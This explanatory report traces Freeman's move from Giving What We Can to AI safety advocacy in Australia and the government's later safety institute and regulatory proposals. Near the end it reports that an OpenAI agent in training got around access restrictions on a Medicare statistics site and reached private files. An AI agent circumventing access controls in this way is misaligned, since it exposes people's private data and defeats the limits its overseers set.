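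But effective altruism was also getting much more attention in those years, including through Sam Harris's podcast and MacAskill's book. New pledges then fell by more than half in 2023, the year after FTX collapsed. Whitfield blamed the slowdown mainly on outside factors, such as the movement's slower growth. If that is fair, outside factors also deserve some credit for the earlier boom.

Freeman had more control over costs. He led the organisation when it took on the extra staff and programmes, although leaving Effective Ventures was only partly its choice. He was also in charge in early 2024, when the first evaluation led it to begin focusing on winning new pledges. New pledges rose by about half that year. Hoeijmakers shares the credit for 2024. Freeman's successors deserve the credit for the 2025 result, although some of the money came from people who had pledged while he was in charge.

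## Leaving Giving What We Can and working on AI policy, from 2024

Freeman announced his resignation on 10 September 2024, to take effect on 3 October. With the separation from Effective Ventures complete, he saw a choice between committing for another three to five years and letting someone else take over. He wrote that the previous 18 months had been hard on him and the organisation, and that he found his "reserves depleting". He wanted more time with his family and felt ready for a change, perhaps to "something more object-level", meaning direct work on a problem instead of raising money for other people's work. He did not say which problem. He planned to take leave until mid-November and then reconsider which causes to focus on.

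The board replied the same day in a message to members, calling him "energetic, committed, and visionary" and crediting him with "tremendous growth" in the reach of the pledge (Giving What We Can, 2024). Boards usually praise chief executives who leave on good terms, so the pledge and donation figures are better evidence of his performance.

In November 2024 the organisation's boards voted unanimously to make Hoeijmakers the permanent chief executive. Kozak, Wilks and colleagues wrote in *Announcing Sjir Hoeijmakers as the new CEO of Giving What We Can* that the search committee had interviewed five candidates in the final stage and heard from staff, funders and partners.

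### What Freeman has said about AI risk

Freeman's known remarks on the subject are few and short. In his June 2023 question session, he called Giving What We Can one of the less risky projects in effective altruism. He said he often worried much more about some longtermist projects, which aim to improve the long-term future, often by reducing the risk of human extinction. He feared they might accidentally do harm, rather than just use up money that could have done more elsewhere. He did not say which projects he meant, or whether any worked on AI.

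In the same session he suggested that Australia might suit policy research on climate change and existential risks (risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects). He cited its coal, uranium and potential for renewable energy, which have little to do with AI.

When he resigned, Freeman thanked dozens of people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Freeman wrote that Yudkowsky had "challenged me to fear an AI apocalypse", and in the same sentence thanked someone else for helping him to love shrimp. He did not say when Yudkowsky had challenged him or how likely he thought such a catastrophe was.

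In March 2025, Freeman wrote that AI might transform society within a few years and that an election was a good time to get politicians to commit to safety policies. He favoured narrow demands that an Australian government could realistically meet, alongside broader work on governing AI.

Freeman has not described changing his mind between 2023 and 2025, and he need not have done so to make these remarks, since a person can fear AI and still worry that some of the people trying to make it safe will do damage. But his priorities at work changed. All five posts he published on the Effective Altruism Forum between his resignation and June 2026 were about Australian AI policy or national security.

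### Good Ancestors

Good Ancestors is a small charity led by Greg Sadler, who spent 15 years in the Australian public service, including time as a senior political adviser. In an appeal for funding, Good Ancestors said it put about 80% of its effort into AI safety. It also works on pandemics and other catastrophes.

The charity looks for a "policy window", a time when conditions make change possible, and then works both in public and in private. It has recruited church groups, unions, animal advocates and youth organisations for its public campaigns, which it calls "outside game". Its "inside game" is briefing ministers, advisers and officials. It reported holding about ten times as many meetings with elected officials as the year before.

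Good Ancestors also listed successes, saying it had persuaded the government to change a fund's rules so that grants could tackle global catastrophic risks, and that officials had used its briefs when making decisions. These claims are hard to check because the charity said it could not share all its evidence publicly. Some of the evidence it did share is ambiguous. Officials told the charity they had heard "similar" ideas from other sources, which it took to be the result of its own campaigning, but those sources may equally have reached the same view independently.

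ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, gave Sadler $65,000 to continue a colleague's policy work. According to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Greg Sadler*, the programme credited the colleague's work with influencing policy on pandemics, charitable tax deductions and AI safety.

Good Ancestors said recent grants, which it did not name, had allowed it to hire Freeman and Emily Grundy, a former AI governance researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Like Giving What We Can under Freeman, it does not want more than half of its money to come from one donor.

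Freeman became the charity's chief operating officer. On 4 May 2026, he used that title to sign an open letter to the agriculture minister, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released under freedom of information law. The more than 125 signatories argued that AI can now give expert-level guidance on making biological weapons, so the materials have become the main obstacle. They wanted Australia to allow imports of synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, which the government could do through existing import permits without a new law.

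Freeman probably joined Good Ancestors between mid-November 2024, when his leave ended, and 24 March 2025, by which time he was announcing one of its campaigns. But he had volunteered for the charity before, so he may have begun the campaign unpaid. It is unclear whether he still works there in December 2026. The latest dated evidence that he did is the letter of May 2026, and his forum profile did not mention the charity that June.

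### The 2025 election campaign

In March 2025, Freeman announced a campaign by Australians for AI Safety, which Good Ancestors coordinates. In an open letter, the group called on the next government to establish an Australian AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models and advise ministers, and to introduce an AI Act with mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. Anyone could sign, though Freeman especially wanted experts and public figures with a connection to Australia.

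The campaign's main argument for an institute was that Australia had already promised one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Australia and other countries had committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes". According to Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), every other signatory had since done so. This was a shrewd argument to use on the Labor government, which had made the commitment itself. It is unclear how specific the promise was, since Australia's AI Safety Institute, on its *About us* page, describes the Seoul Declaration more loosely as a commitment to advance the science of AI safety.

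The campaigners also compared AI to aviation, which they said had flourished because strict safety rules gave people confidence to fly. They cited a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG in which only a third of Australians trusted AI and more than three-quarters wanted stronger regulation. Those answers show support for regulation in general, but they don't show that the public wanted these two policies or that regulation would make people use AI more.

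Alongside the letter, the campaign ran a scorecard of where parties and local candidates stood, and voters could use its website to email candidates who had not replied. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) showed support mainly outside the big parties. The Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party and Trumpet of Patriots backed both demands, as did Senator David Pocock and other independents. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes". Neither Labor nor the conservative Coalition took a clear position on either demand, though the Coalition accused Labor of inaction.

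Freeman had thought that minor parties and independents might have considerable influence, because forecasts gave about a 40% chance that no party would win a majority. Labor won a large majority in May, so the promises the campaign had collected gave it little leverage. The campaign turned to the new ministers instead. Its letter had hundreds of signatures by the time Tim Ayres received it on his first day as industry minister, and the campaign also sent it to his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton. Australians for AI Safety's *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025) reports that tens of thousands of people had used the scorecard, but not whether it had changed anyone's vote.

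### The Australian AI Safety Institute

The government met the first demand six months later. On 25 November 2025, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton announced a body to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and advise where laws might need updating. The campaign had asked for an independent institute, but the ministers put this one inside Ayres's department.

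Good Ancestors then asked 139 people with expertise in AI safety and policy what would attract them to work at the institute. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that 90% would be put off by an overly bureaucratic culture, and more than half by a budget below $10 million a year. The biggest attraction was the chance to build strong international connections. 58% wanted the institute to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy, 31% wanted it to concentrate on catastrophic risks, and 11% preferred the broader harms alone. The strong support for work on catastrophic risks is unsurprising in a group chosen for its expertise in AI safety.

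In December, Freeman co-wrote a post urging Australians to apply for the institute's first jobs. The post used the same kind of counterfactual reasoning that Giving What We Can applied to donations. One more good applicant might make little difference in Britain or the United States, which already had many trained candidates, but Australia had few, so the gap between a strong applicant and the next-best one was probably larger. Good early staff would also attract others. Freeman and his colleagues thought Australia could set an example abroad, as it had by requiring plain packaging for tobacco.

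They advised people to apply even if they did not meet every requirement, and offered help with obstacles such as relocation and security clearances. The advertised salaries ranged from about $99,000 for a junior risk specialist to $200,000 for the head of research and testing. Good Ancestors said it had no formal relationship with the institute, but it had an interest in who applied because the first staff would help decide how seriously the institute took catastrophic risks.

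By July 2026 the institute was operating, led by Kate Conroy. Charlton, in *AI Safety Forum*, told a conference in Sydney that it had begun testing the most advanced AI models in its first month. It had signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts to share testing methods. It and the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, were studying how AI agents that are safe individually can cause harm when they interact. It was also supporting research on how people can check the behaviour of very capable systems. This is close to what the campaign wanted, although the institute advises regulators and has no power to regulate. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) called for more ambition.

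The campaign may have contributed to the institute's creation. The timing is suggestive, and Good Ancestors had access to people in government. Ayres and Charlton did not mention the campaign when they announced the institute, though ministers rarely credit lobbyists. There were also plenty of other reasons to create one. Australia had made its commitment in Seoul, other countries had built institutes, and Pocock had recommended one during a Senate inquiry in 2024. The Australian Council of Trade Unions had campaigned for a government response to AI, as its *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025) pointed out. The Australian branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, counted the institute as one of its three main policy goals.

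The campaign probably made it harder for the government to ignore what it had signed in Seoul, but it is unknown whether ministers would have acted anyway. Freeman's own contribution was smaller than the campaign's, because Australians for AI Safety had already called for an institute, in a submission by more than 40 experts, before he joined the staff. The safety scientist Paul Salmon, who signed the 2025 letter, was about to start as a research lead at the institute when Charlton spoke. The institute could easily have hired him without the letter, since Australia has few such experts.

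### From existing laws to mandatory safeguards

The government resisted the second demand for longer. In July 2026 Charlton still preferred to work through existing regulators, which he said would mean "faster rules" from people who already understood their sectors. This is a serious objection to a single AI Act, since a medicines regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a new AI agency would. However, it is less persuasive for a general-purpose model that can both write legal advice and attack a computer network, because no sector's regulator is clearly responsible for it.

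In the same week, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that his government would legislate national standards for AI, probably in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* described this as a significant change of policy. At that stage the plan, as set out by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton in *AI in Australia's interests*, was mostly about the energy and water that data centres use and about protecting artists' work. A list of safety priorities, including privacy, workplace safety and online harm, followed a week later. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities*, welcomed the government's renewed energy but questioned whether the plan was coherent.

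Then OpenAI admitted that on 18 June 2026 one of its agents, still in training, had got around restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached private files. The company did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a generic email address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A government review made 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of such incidents.

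On 10 November 2026 Albanese proposed an AI safety regulator and a set of binding duties for companies that offer frontier AI in Australia. As So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, listed them, companies would have to:

- keep models secure throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government
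- let independent assessors examine their models
- publish and maintain safety frameworks
- adapt as the technology and the rules change

White explained in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute. It could also fine companies that broke the rules, though the government has not said how large the fines would be. The duties are not yet binding, and the government intends to put them into the standards legislation it had already planned.

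The evidence that the campaign influenced these proposals is weaker than the evidence that it influenced the institute. The government presented them as a response to the breach, and The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported them that way. Politicians in a hurry could plausibly have used ideas that Good Ancestors had already prepared, but others had been preparing ideas too. Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* describes a meeting at Parliament House in May 2026 where experts on AI safety and national security spoke to Ayres, Charlton and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles.

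The emails that the department released show that Good Ancestors was mostly discussing copyright with Charlton's office that same month. The charity proposed that AI companies pay for a permit to train models in Australia, with an effective way for rights holders to opt out. A separate public fund would compensate creators. Two months later the government promised that artists would control the use of Australian works to train AI, including the price. This sounds stricter than an opt-out, though White & Case's *Australian AI Update* noted that the government had given no further details. Good Ancestors evidently had access to the people making the decision, who seem to have decided on something else. The department removed the email writers' names, so Freeman's part in these discussions is unknown.

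The November proposals also leave out some of what the campaign had asked for. Albanese's six duties do not include the clear liability for developers and deployers that was in the campaign's proposed AI Act in 2025. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), Chetan Arora, who studies AI agents at Monash University, called the proposals a good first step but said that companies report a breach only after it has happened. He said the Medicare agent had a vague goal and no instruction to stop when a system denied it access. He wanted companies to document what each agent may do unsupervised, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. His colleague Geoff Webb wanted the law to make clear that those who create and deploy AI systems are responsible for what they do.
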